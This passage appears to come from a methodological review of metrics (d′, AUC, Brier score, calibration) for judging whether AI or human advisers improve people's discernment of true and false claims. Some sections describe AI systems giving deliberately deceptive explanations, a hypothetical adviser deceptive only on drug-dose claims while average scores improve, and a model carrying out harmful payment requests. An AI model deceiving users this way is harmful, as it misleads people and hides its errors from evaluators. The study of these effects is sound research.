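| After the informing adviser | 68 | 32 | 36 | 1.68 | 0 | 0.80 |
| After the one-sided adviser | 56 | 52.8 | 3.2 | 0.48 | −0.60 | 0.58 |
| After the agreeing adviser | 58 | 42 | 16 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.60 |

The agreeing adviser quadruples the rating gap but does not change d′ or AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, and the judge still ranks the claims in the same order. So neither measure shows any harm, even though the judge is now 90% certain of each of 40 wrong answers.

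Like accuracy, d′ and AUC also reward a judge for copying an adviser who is usually right.

### Why the gap can change when discrimination doesn't

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that the difference between mean ratings of true and false claims is a weak measure because it is affected by response criteria, the cut-offs people use to turn evidence into ratings. They recommend signal-detection measures such as AUC instead.

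The arithmetic is short. On a scale from 1 to 7, a mean rating is 1 plus the share of claims rated 2 or higher, plus the share rated 3 or higher, and so on up to 7. The rating gap is therefore the sum of H − F over the six cut-offs between ratings:

rating gap = (H₂ − F₂) + (H₃ − F₃) + … + (H₇ − F₇)

H₂ is the share of true claims rated 2 or higher. Each pair of H and F is a point on the ROC curve, but the difference between them depends on where along the curve the cut-off falls. For a judge with a d′ of 1, a cut-off at the midpoint gives an H of 69% and an F of 31%, a difference of 38 points. If the cut-off moves down by one standard deviation, H becomes 93% and F 69%. The difference shrinks by more than a third, to 24 points, even though the judge is just as good at telling true from false. An adviser can increase the difference just as easily by moving a strict judge's cut-offs toward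 the middle.

### The dispute over inoculation games

This problem underlies a long-running dispute over games that teach people to recognise misinformation. In the two best-known, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players learn common techniques for producing false news. The games are based on inoculation, the idea that a weakened dose of manipulation protects people against full-strength manipulation. Earlier studies had people rate the reliability or manipulativeness of news items before and after playing, and compared the mean ratings. They usually included a control group that played Tetris or did nothing.

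Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of these studies with ROC curves. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination but led players to rate all the news as more likely to be false. The one-sided adviser in the three-adviser example, who always argues "false", has the same effect. The reanalysis was not preregistered, but an earlier experiment by Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke also found very strong statistical evidence that discrimination did not differ between its training conditions.

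Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that general doubt can be worse than gullibility. In their example, someone who rejects the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines endangers their own and other people's health, while someone who believes that 5G masts cause the disease may at worst damage a mast. The comparison is debatable, but it supports Guay and colleagues' recommendation to examine belief in true claims too.

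Supporters of inoculation have since used signal detection theory too. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues that found gains in discrimination. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote one of the original studies of a fake-news game, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Guo and colleagues also cite a trial in which inoculation improved discernment only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. The meta-analysis covers psychological inoculation in general, so its finding could be correct even if the two games mainly produce doubt. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of such games, notes that researchers still disagree about whether the games improve discernment or increase scepticism of all news.

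### Gap and AUC on the same data

Guo and colleagues tested a written briefing on persuasion strategies common in false claims, and reported both the rating gap and AUC. Their first experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of human participants. The model answered as 50 simulated American adults and rated the believability of 280 claims from 1 to 7. AI wrote the 240 false claims, and the 40 true ones were about the same events. One version of the briefing added a reminder that a claim is not false just because it uses a persuasion strategy.

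| Briefing given to the simulated personas | Rating gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.682 |
| Reminder to think about accuracy | 0.77 | 0.666 |
| Persuasion strategies | 1.61 | 0.818 |
| Persuasion strategies plus the reminder about them | 2.06 | 0.812 |

Learning about the strategies improved both measures. Adding the reminder widened the gap by another 0.45 points, with a very small p-value, but did not improve AUC. The reminder seems to have spread the model's ratings further apart without improving how it ranked the claims. A researcher who looked only at the gap would have counted this as better discernment.

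The second experiment used 749 real people, and the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Compared with no briefing, the version with the reminder widened the rating gap by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance (p = .39), and raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.80, which was just significant (p = .047). Differences in how widely people spread their ratings add noise to the gap but not to AUC, so the AUC result might reflect a real gain that the gap was too noisy to detect. The evidence is weak, though, because the gap was the preregistered main outcome and AUC was a secondary one. Fewer people also completed the strategy briefings (85% compared with 92%), so those who remained may have been more motivated.

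The briefing did not make these participants more cynical. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, including two that received no information about strategies. This average is easier to interpret than either measure of discernment, which illustrates why Guay and colleagues want separate results for true claims. In the simulated experiments, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave more cynical ratings when it received the strategies without the reminder. Its belief ratings for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, those for false claims did not fall, and the gap between them halved.

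*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds the criterion, c, to the comparison. A positive change in c means more scepticism. Each subject rated the credibility of 250 AI-generated items and 250 items based on guidance from public agencies, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after various warnings. The subjects were all language models, so the results illustrate how the metrics behave rather than how people do.

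| Model and message | Rating gap | AUC | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, AI-generated examples | 0.38 → 0.44 | 0.672 → 0.674 | +0.31 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, unrelated text | 0.38 → 0.44 | 0.672 → 0.671 | +0.28 |
| Gemma-2-27B, AI-generated examples | 0.61 → 0.48 | 0.755 → 0.683 | +0.12 |
| Gemma-2-27B, fact-checked falsehoods | 0.61 → 0.76 | 0.755 → 0.827 | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, general advice to be sceptical | 0.62 → 1.37 | 0.726 → 0.821 | +1.36 |

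For LLaMA, an irrelevant message widened the gap as much as the examples meant to teach it, and AUC barely changed either way. Gemma became better at telling true items from false ones after seeing fact-checked falsehoods, and worse after seeing AI-generated examples. GPT-OSS became more sceptical and also better at telling them apart, so a large change in c does not rule out a real improvement.

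The LLaMA results also show that c is a poor summary of average belief. After the AI-generated examples, c rose by 0.31, which suggests more scepticism, but the model's mean ratings of both kinds of item also rose slightly. This can happen because c describes one cut-off on the rating scale, and ratings elsewhere on the scale can move the other way.

A larger problem is that most of the "misinformation" in these ratings was not false. Two annotators checked 150 of the AI-generated items and classified 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. Any discernment score depends on correct labels. With these labels, the scores measure how well models separate AI-generated text from official guidance.

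Kanaan and colleagues also checked whether better discrimination led to safer behaviour. They gave five models deliberately false notices, along with a user's request to act on them, such as by making a payment. Warnings improved every model's AUC on these notices, but Qwen3-14B carried out 97% to 99% of the harmful requests with or without warnings. Harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common when the models were not asked to rate credibility. This doesn't show that people respond the same way, but an experiment that asks judges to rate every claim may make them more careful than they would otherwise be.

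### Honest and deceptive explanations

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's false reasons affect people's discernment. The paper describes 23,840 ratings of news headlines by 1,192 people, but its breakdown shows that about half of these people rated trivia statements instead. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), analyses only the headlines, with 11,780 ratings from 589 people, though one line of its methods section still gives the larger number.

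Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict, and the participant could revise the rating. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

Wrong verdicts from the AI raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones. When the AI also gave a reason, belief in false headlines rose by a further 0.32 points and belief in true ones fell by a further 0.72. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the explanations narrowed the gap between ratings of true and false headlines by a further 1.04 points. But the regression included interaction terms, and if the 0.72 is one of them, it is already the difference between the effects on true and false headlines, so the explanations narrowed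 the gap by 0.72 points. On either reading, false verdicts reduced discernment more when they came with an explanation.

A change in response bias can't explain this result, because it would have moved ratings of true and false headlines in the same direction. But the mean ratings could also have changed this way if participants became less sure, lowering their ratings of true headlines and raising their ratings of false ones toward the middle of the scale. Separating confusion from reversals of belief would require AUC or the share of headlines whose ratings ended up on the wrong side of the midpoint.

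The papers' best-known claim, that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, rests on a weaker measure. Danry and colleagues defined belief change as the absolute difference between the first and second ratings, so a participant who rejected a deceptive explanation and moved their rating in the opposite direction also counted as persuaded. A ceiling effect may also contribute, since someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation but down by 3 after a deceptive one. The comparison was not preregistered, and it doesn't show that falsehoods are inherently more persuasive.

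Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less effective (p = .02) when they were logically invalid, meaning that the stated reason would not have supported the verdict even if true. This suggests that some participants evaluated the reasons. For true headlines, the effect of invalid reasons was not significant.

### Telling good advice from bad

Researchers can apply the same formulas to advice. The claim becomes "the adviser's answer is right", H is the share of right answers that judges accept, and F is the share of wrong answers they accept. The table converts the accuracy figures from the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues into H and F. For people working alone, the table shows how often they would have agreed with an adviser they never heard.

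| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0 |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

Judges in all three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well (d′), whether or not they had received advice. The advice changed their willingness to accept whatever the adviser argued for (c), and Claude's advantage over the human persuaders came entirely from a larger shift in c. These are averages over many people and questions, so small differences in d′ mean little.

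The conversations that Recchia and colleagues studied seem to have helped judges a little in telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The judges accepted about 82% of the right answers and 62.5% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.60 and a c of −0.62. Their first guesses alone would have given a d′ of 0.25 if those guesses had been equally accurate on the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

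In both experiments, a belief-shift measure would have combined any change in discrimination with the judges' greater readiness to agree. Calculating d′ and c separately is useful because raising d′ helps people regardless of how often the adviser is right, while the benefit of lowering c depends on that rate.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for d′ assumes that true and false claims vary equally in how convincing they seem. They often don't, since false claims may range from clever fabrications to obvious nonsense. Suppose ratings of how convincing claims seem have a standard deviation of 1 point for true claims and 1.5 points for false ones, and true claims average 1 point higher. A judge with a cut-off halfway between the averages has an H of 69% and an F of 37%, which gives a d′ of 0.83. A one-sided adviser then persuades the judge to lower the cut-off by 1.5 points. H rises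 to 98% and F to 75%. The resulting d′ of 1.33 suggests that the adviser has greatly improved the judge's discrimination, even though accuracy on a balanced set of claims has fallen from 66% to 61%.

An ROC curve from a detailed rating scale avoids this error. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that Batailler and colleagues (2022), who first applied signal detection theory to fake news, used d′ and c from a single cut-off but recommended ROC analysis for future work.

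AUC also depends on the cut-off when the rating scale is coarse. With only two rating levels, as in the three-adviser example, AUC equals (1 + H − F) / 2, which is the accuracy on a balanced set. The one-sided adviser lowers AUC by 0.020, but 0.016 of that drop would have occurred even if d′ had stayed at 0.51.

Every discernment score also depends on which claims the researchers choose. Suppose the example included another 50 false claims so absurd that the judge always rejected them. F would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the judge's initial d′ would rise from 0.51 to 1.09, although the judge would be no better at assessing the original claims. This is why Modirrousta-Galian and Higham restricted their conclusion to comparable items, and why Guo and colleagues matched the length and events of their true and false claims. Danry and colleagues used only 28 headlines, chosen partly for the quality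 of the explanations that GPT-3 produced for them. Guay and colleagues describe a standard way to account for the choice of headlines by calculating uncertainty across both participants and headlines. This shows how much the result might change with similar headlines, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set.

Finally, calculating d′ reliably requires many answers from each person. Participants in the experiment by Guo and colleagues each rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones. A judge who accepts each true claim with a probability of 80% would accept all seven about 21% of the time. H would then be 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a hit to the count and one claim to the total. Seven hits out of seven become 7.5 out of 8, with a z of 1.53, while 50 out of 50 become 50.5 out of 51, with a z of 2.33, so a perfect record scores higher on a longer test. AUC never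 becomes infinite, but for one person with 7 true and 13 false claims its standard error is about 0.12, three times the average improvement that Guo and colleagues found. AUC can therefore help compare groups as large as those in the experiment, but it can hardly show whether an adviser misled a particular person.

Pooling everyone's answers before calculating d′ avoids infinite values but can underestimate d′ when judges differ in how lenient they are. Take two judges who both have a d′ of 2, one very lenient and one very strict. The lenient judge has an H of 98% and an F of 50%, and the strict judge has an H of 50% and an F of 2%. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. An adviser who persuaded both judges to use the same cut-off would raise the pooled d′ to 2 without helping either of them tell true claims from false ones.

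## Calibration and the Brier score

The harm done by the agreeing adviser doesn't show up in d′ or AUC, because neither depends on how sure the judge is. Calibration does, because it compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a well-calibrated judge gives 80% to fifty claims, about forty of them will be true.

A reliability curve graphs a judge's calibration. Researchers group the claims by the probability the judge stated, then plot the share of true claims in each group against that probability. A perfectly calibrated judge's points fall on the diagonal. An overconfident judge's curve is flatter than the diagonal, because claims rated near 100% are true less often than stated and claims rated near 0% are true more often.

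In the three-adviser example, each curve has two points. Before advice, 60% of the claims rated 0.6 are true and 40% of those rated 0.4 are true, so both points lie on the diagonal. After the informing adviser, they are still on the diagonal but farther apart, at 0.2 and 0.8. After the one-sided adviser, they are slightly below the diagonal, at 56% and 36%. After the agreeing adviser, only 60% of the claims rated 0.9 are true, while 40% of those rated 0.1 are true.

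Real judges look more like the last case. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, most clearly when they reported confidence above 80%.

### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace it to a 1950 paper by Brier and to a tradition of forecast evaluation that began in meteorology. A perfect judge scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, which *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), a test of AI forecasts, uses as a basic benchmark.

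The square matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a judge believes that a claim has probability p of being true but reports r. The judge expects a penalty of (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p:

expected score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a judge believes an event has probability p and reports r, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the second term depends on r, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when r equals p, so reporting their actual belief gives the judge the lowest (best) expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. For example, a judge who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.30 from reporting 100% and 0.25 from reporting 50%.

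Simpler scoring rules often lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, the same judge would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. Alongside the Brier score, Rahman and colleagues report one such measure, the truth-aligned confidence shift, which in effect counts confidence in right answers as positive and confidence in wrong answers as negative. Debate raised it by about 15 points both among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and among sceptics, while consultancy raised it by 6.9 points among sceptics and lowered it by 12.6 among mainstream judges. The agreeing adviser would also raise it, from 12 points to 18, since any general rise in confidence increases it when the judge is right more often than wrong.

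A proper rule can also determine payment. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked them, before and after an AI recommendation, how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. The squared error of one randomly chosen report set the participant's chance of winning a $6 bonus. A proper rule guarantees honest reports only from people who understand it or trust what the experimenter says about it. Kovach and colleagues cite earlier work in which detailed information about such a rule led to less truthful reports. They therefore told participants only that honesty would maximise their chance of the bonus, and offered the details afterwards.

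### Murphy's decomposition

A single Brier score mixes what a judge knows with how well the judge's confidence fits it. In 1973 Murphy showed how to separate them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

With the claims grouped by stated probability, the terms are:

- Reliability is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of true claims in each group, averaged over all claims. Despite the name, a higher value is worse.
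- Resolution is the squared gap between the share of true claims in each group and the base rate of true claims in the whole set, averaged over all claims. It is high when the judge's ratings sort true claims from false ones.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the test set, and peaks at 0.25 when half the claims are true.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
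|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 0 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.240 |
| After the informing adviser | 0 | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| After the one-sided adviser | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| After the agreeing adviser | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.330 |

The informing adviser raises resolution ninefold and leaves the judge perfectly calibrated, while the agreeing adviser adds no resolution and makes the judge badly calibrated. The Brier score is the first metric on which the agreeing adviser is clearly the worst. The one-sided adviser hardly changes the score, just as it hardly changed accuracy.

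Equal Brier scores can hide different problems. On a balanced set, a judge who is right on 80% of the claims but always claims certainty scores 0.20, and so does a perfectly calibrated judge who is right on about 72%. The first judge would benefit from stating less confidence, while the second would benefit from more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore use the decomposition to compare five ways of organising a team of AI agents, since different ways may produce the same total score.

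### Base rates and skill scores

Suppose that 80% of the claims are true and a judge answers 0.8 every time without reading any of them. The judge's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, the same as the informed judge's score on the balanced set. Reliability and resolution are both zero. The score is low only because the test set is more predictable, with an uncertainty of 0.16 instead of 0.25.

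Brier scores from different test sets are hard to compare. The human crowd in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* scored 0.19, while the general public scored 0.121 on another forecasting benchmark that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite. The second set of questions may have been easier.

The base rate can also make an adviser look better than it is. The judge's Brier score got slightly worse with the one-sided adviser on the balanced set, but if the judge responds to that adviser in the same way on a set where 80% of the claims are true, the score improves from 0.24 to about 0.22.

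A skill score measures a judge against a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (judge's Brier score / reference Brier score)

The usual reference forecast is the base rate for every claim. *Change My View?* (2026), which tests how well language models predict whether someone in an online discussion will change their mind, calls this the climatological baseline, a term from weather forecasting. Against this reference, the judge who always answers 0.8 gets a skill score of 0. On the balanced set, the example judge scores 0.04 before advice, 0.36 after the informing adviser, 0.02 after the one-sided adviser and −0.32 after the agreeing adviser.

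The remedy is only partial, because the reference forecast uses the exact base rate, which the judge may have no way of knowing. Suppose the informed judge rates the set with 80% true claims, with the same hit rate of 0.8, false-positive rate of 0.2 and two ratings. The Brier score is still 0.16, but the skill score drops from 0.36 to 0. The judge knows as much as before, but 94% of the claims rated 0.8 and 50% of those rated 0.2 are now true, so the ratings are no longer calibrated as they were on the balanced set.

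Comparing the judge's score after advice with the same judge's score before it avoids this penalty. Measured this way, the informing adviser reduces error by a third on either set. But the one-sided adviser increases error by 2% on the balanced set and reduces it by 9% on the other, so researchers still need a balanced set, or separate results for true and false claims.

### When a good score misleads

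A judge can become perfectly calibrated by no longer trying to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose an adviser convinces the judge that nobody can know anything about these claims, and the judge answers 0.5 to all of them. Because exactly half are true, reliability is zero. Resolution is also zero, and the Brier score is 0.25. This is slightly worse than the judge's original 0.24, so the total at least reflects the harm.

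The Brier score can improve when a judge who starts out overconfident loses knowledge. If the same adviser meets the judge after the agreeing adviser has finished, the score improves from 0.33 to 0.25, even though the judge loses the little knowledge that remained. The improvement is real in one respect, since a judge at 0.5 will no longer rely heavily on 40 wrong answers. But an experimenter who reported only calibration or the Brier score would credit an adviser who taught the judge nothing. The loss appears in resolution, which falls from 0.01 to 0.

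Compliance can also score well. A judge who copies an adviser with a 75% success rate and states 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.1875. The Brier score can distinguish an adviser who makes people more accurate from one who only makes them more certain, but, like accuracy, it can't distinguish learning from well-placed deference.

An adviser that is helpful on most claims but deceptive on the most important ones is harder to detect. Suppose an adviser works like the informing adviser on 95 claims, but on five claims about drug doses it leads the judge to the wrong side at the same confidence of 80%. The Brier score still improves, from 0.24 to 0.184. The reliability curve shows only slight miscalibration, because 76% of the claims rated 0.8 are true, so the five deceptions look like ordinary errors. They would be easier to spot if the adviser left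 the judge 95% sure of the wrong answers, but the average score would still improve with up to ten such claims in the hundred.

Researchers can respond by weighting the claims. If each drug-dose claim counts twenty times as much as any other, and the judge initially did as well on those claims as on the rest, the weighted Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.41. Fixed weights keep the score proper because honest reporting is still the best strategy on each claim. But someone has to decide in advance which claims matter, and an adviser's hidden aim may involve claims that nobody thought to weight.

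A forecasting experiment suggests that average scores can hide flaws in an AI's advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and Park (2024) gave some of their 991 participants an AI assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. These participants still forecast considerably more accurately than a control group, which used a weaker model that offered no specific forecasts.

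### What models know and what users think they know

A judge can also estimate how likely the AI adviser's answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's estimates with the model's own internal confidence. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025) and has become a standard reference for calibration in human use of AI.

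A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer before writing one, but ordinary users never see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues recorded them for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and for a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. In total, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

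The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matched its actual accuracy and how well participants' confidence in the model matched that accuracy. The researchers measured it using expected calibration error, which is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across groups of similar confidence ratings, weighted by group size. This resembles Murphy's reliability term, but uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. The error was much larger for people than for the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

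The discrimination gap concerns which answers are right. Here the researchers used AUC, applied to right and wrong answers instead of true and false claims:

| | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People who read the standard explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the model had information that would have helped them.

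Reporting both gaps matters because it is easy to do well on either measure alone. The model was right on 63% of the trivia questions, so a participant who stated 63% confidence in every answer would have had no calibration error and an AUC of 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for models, between estimating the average error rate and identifying which answers are wrong. It reports AUC values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 across models and methods on realistic factual questions. Even if a model conveyed its confidence perfectly, users would therefore be unable to identify many of its errors.

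A second experiment varied the wording of the explanations. Participants' confidence fell when an explanation opened with "I am not sure". Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with doubtful phrases for answers the model was unsure of. Both gaps narrowed. This was a simulation on existing data, and no participant used a system that chose its wording this way. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not improve. They knew when to doubt the model but had no better answers of their own. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer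 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The size of the calibration gap depends on how often the adviser is right. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and on these GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and PaLM 2 50%. A participant with a realistic idea of how well a model answers easier, everyday questions would have looked overconfident on this set. The discrimination gap is less affected, because adding ten points to every confidence rating doesn't change AUC.

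Kovach and colleagues found the opposite error with a more accurate adviser. Their AI was right about 76% of the time, but participants put its accuracy at 67% on average. Those told the true figure still said 68%. The AI gave its recommendation without an explanation, which may have made it less convincing. Another possible explanation is that people guess about 70% for any AI, which would lead them to overrate one that is right half the time and underrate one that is right three-quarters of the time. Neither experiment shows that people generally trust AI too much or too little.

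### Brier scores before and after advice

Rahman and colleagues are among the few to report people's Brier scores both before and after AI advice. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. They present the lower final score after debate as better calibration, but a Brier score can also fall because people get more answers right.

Murphy's decomposition helps here, with one change. These judges gave a verdict and their confidence in it, so the outcome is whether the verdict was right, and the base rate is the judge's own accuracy. The uncertainty term is then accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which an adviser can change. (In the three-adviser example, the totals stay the same under this version, but the informing adviser's gain appears as a fall in uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16.) Combining the reported Brier scores with the accuracy figures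 gives:

| | Brier score | Uncertainty | Remainder (reliability − resolution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

More than half of the improvement with debate comes from the rise in accuracy. The rest comes from confidence ratings that better match whether the answers are correct, which is consistent with the better calibration Khan and colleagues found after debates. With consultancy, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so nearly all of the damage comes from the confidence ratings. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed most of the harm.

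All four remainders are positive, so the judges would have scored better by always stating their average accuracy as their confidence. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale.

The experiment by Kovach and colleagues, which has 60,252 pairs of ratings from before and after advice, would suit a similar analysis. In their main figures, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, but accuracy doesn't change when a rating moves without crossing 50%. When participants were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI disagreed, their average rating fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. A judge who made exactly that change would keep the same answer, but their expected Brier score would improve if such answers are right less than 87.6% of the time, the midpoint between the two ratings.

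### Few questions, coarse bins and ambiguous scales

Individual Brier scores are noisy. On each claim, the informed judge in the example gets a penalty of either 0.04 or 0.64. With seven claims, the standard error of the average is about 0.09, which is larger than the 0.08 improvement the informing adviser produced. With 160 claims, the number of faces each participant rated in Kovach and colleagues' study, it would be about 0.02. Rahman's judges completed between six and nine tasks on average in each format, and Carro and colleagues' judges saw only one debate each, so neither study provides much information about a particular person's calibration.

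A single question can also change how two assistants compare. In Schoenegger and Park's forecasting experiment, participants answered six questions. Across all six, the overconfident assistant and one designed to give high-quality advice each raised accuracy by between 24% and 28%. Without one outlying question, the overconfident assistant raised it by 29% and the other by 41%. Separating the Brier score into Murphy's terms takes even more data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov scored their five AI systems on 100 questions, and no difference between two systems remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

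Pooling participants helps when there are too few ratings per person, which is why Steyvers and colleagues calculated calibration error for whole groups. But individual errors can cancel out in a pool. If two judges both say 80%, and one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%, together they look perfectly calibrated.

The same cancellation happens inside bins, the ranges into which researchers sort continuous ratings. Suppose a bin runs from 80% to 100%. Half of its claims are rated 82% and prove true 98% of the time, and the other half are rated 98% and prove true 82% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the measured error is zero. Narrower bins reduce this problem but hold fewer ratings, so chance can make a well-calibrated judge look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated judge rates ten claims at 80%, the share that prove true will differ from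 80% by about ten percentage points on average. Murphy's three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when all the ratings in each bin are identical.

Finally, a confidence rating may not be a probability. A judge choosing between "true" and "false" has a 50% chance of being right by guessing, but on a scale from 0 to 100 someone who is guessing may well choose 0. Suppose a judge gives a confidence of 20 and is right. If 20 is treated as a probability of 20%, the penalty is 0.64. If the judge took 0 to mean a pure guess and 100 to mean certainty, 20 corresponds to a probability of 60% and the penalty is 0.16. Rahman's scale had this range, so some of the poor scores may reflect how judges interpreted the scale.

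A scale from 50 to 100 removes the ambiguity but biases guessers' answers upward. Their correct answer is 50, the bottom of the scale, so careless slider movements can only make them look overconfident.

Carro and colleagues labelled the ends of their confidence scale "not at all" and "extremely" confident, so the ratings have no fixed meaning as probabilities. They tested whether more confident judgments were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for the 27.6% of judgments with confidence of at least 85. Like AUC, this check uses only the order of the ratings, so it works on any scale but can't detect an adviser who makes everyone more confident by the same amount.

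## Confidence inflation: more certain without being more correct

Comparing average confidence with accuracy can reveal the uniform rise in confidence that AUC misses. When a judge decides whether claims are true, confidence is the probability the judge gives to the chosen answer, so a rating of 0.1 means 90% confidence in "false". Then:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

confidence inflation = overconfidence after advice − overconfidence before advice

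In the three-adviser example, the judge starts with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so overconfidence is zero.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Confidence inflation | Wrong answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 60% | 60% | 0 | – | 40 | 60% |
| After the informing adviser | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| After the one-sided adviser | 60% | 58% | +2 points | +2 points | 42 | 60% |
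| After the agreeing adviser | 90% | 60% | +30 points | +30 points | 40 | 90% |

The informing adviser raises confidence by 20 points and the agreeing adviser by 30, so an experimenter who recorded only confidence would find them similar. A rise in confidence is evidence of a problem only when accuracy does not rise with it, as in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where judges became much more confident and slightly less accurate.

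The one-sided adviser produces little overall overconfidence, because the judge's overconfidence in one answer is partly offset by underconfidence in the other. After the advice, the judge answers "true" 72 times, is right 56% of those times, and is overconfident by about 4 points. The judge answers "false" 28 times, is right 64% of those times, and is underconfident by about 4 points. Calculating overconfidence separately for each answer would reveal the bias.

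Overconfidence also depends on the base rate of true claims. On a set with 80% true claims, the one-sided adviser's judge would be right 71% of the time with the same 60% confidence, and would therefore look underconfident by 11 points. Inflation can also improve calibration when a judge starts out underconfident. If a judge is right 75% of the time but only 60% confident, an adviser who raises confidence to 75% without changing accuracy produces 15 points of inflation by the formula but removes the underconfidence. Researchers should therefore report overconfidence before and after advice as well as the change.

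### Confidence among judges who are wrong

Confidence in wrong answers matters because people act on it. Someone who is 60% sure of a wrong dose may look it up, while someone who is 90% sure probably won't.

This measure is easy to misread, however, because it ignores how many answers are wrong. The informing adviser halves the number of wrong answers, but it looks harmful on this measure because average confidence in wrong answers rises from 60% to 80%. Multiplying the share of wrong answers by the average confidence in them accounts for both changes. The result is 24% before advice, 16% after the informing adviser, 25% after the one-sided adviser and 36% after the agreeing adviser.

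Average confidence among people who are wrong can also rise without anyone becoming more confident. Suppose ten people are wrong, five with 60% confidence and five with 90%, so their average is 75%. If an adviser corrects only the five less confident people, the average among those still wrong rises to 90%. Measuring the change in confidence only among people who were wrong both before and after the advice avoids this problem.

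### Knowing which answers are right

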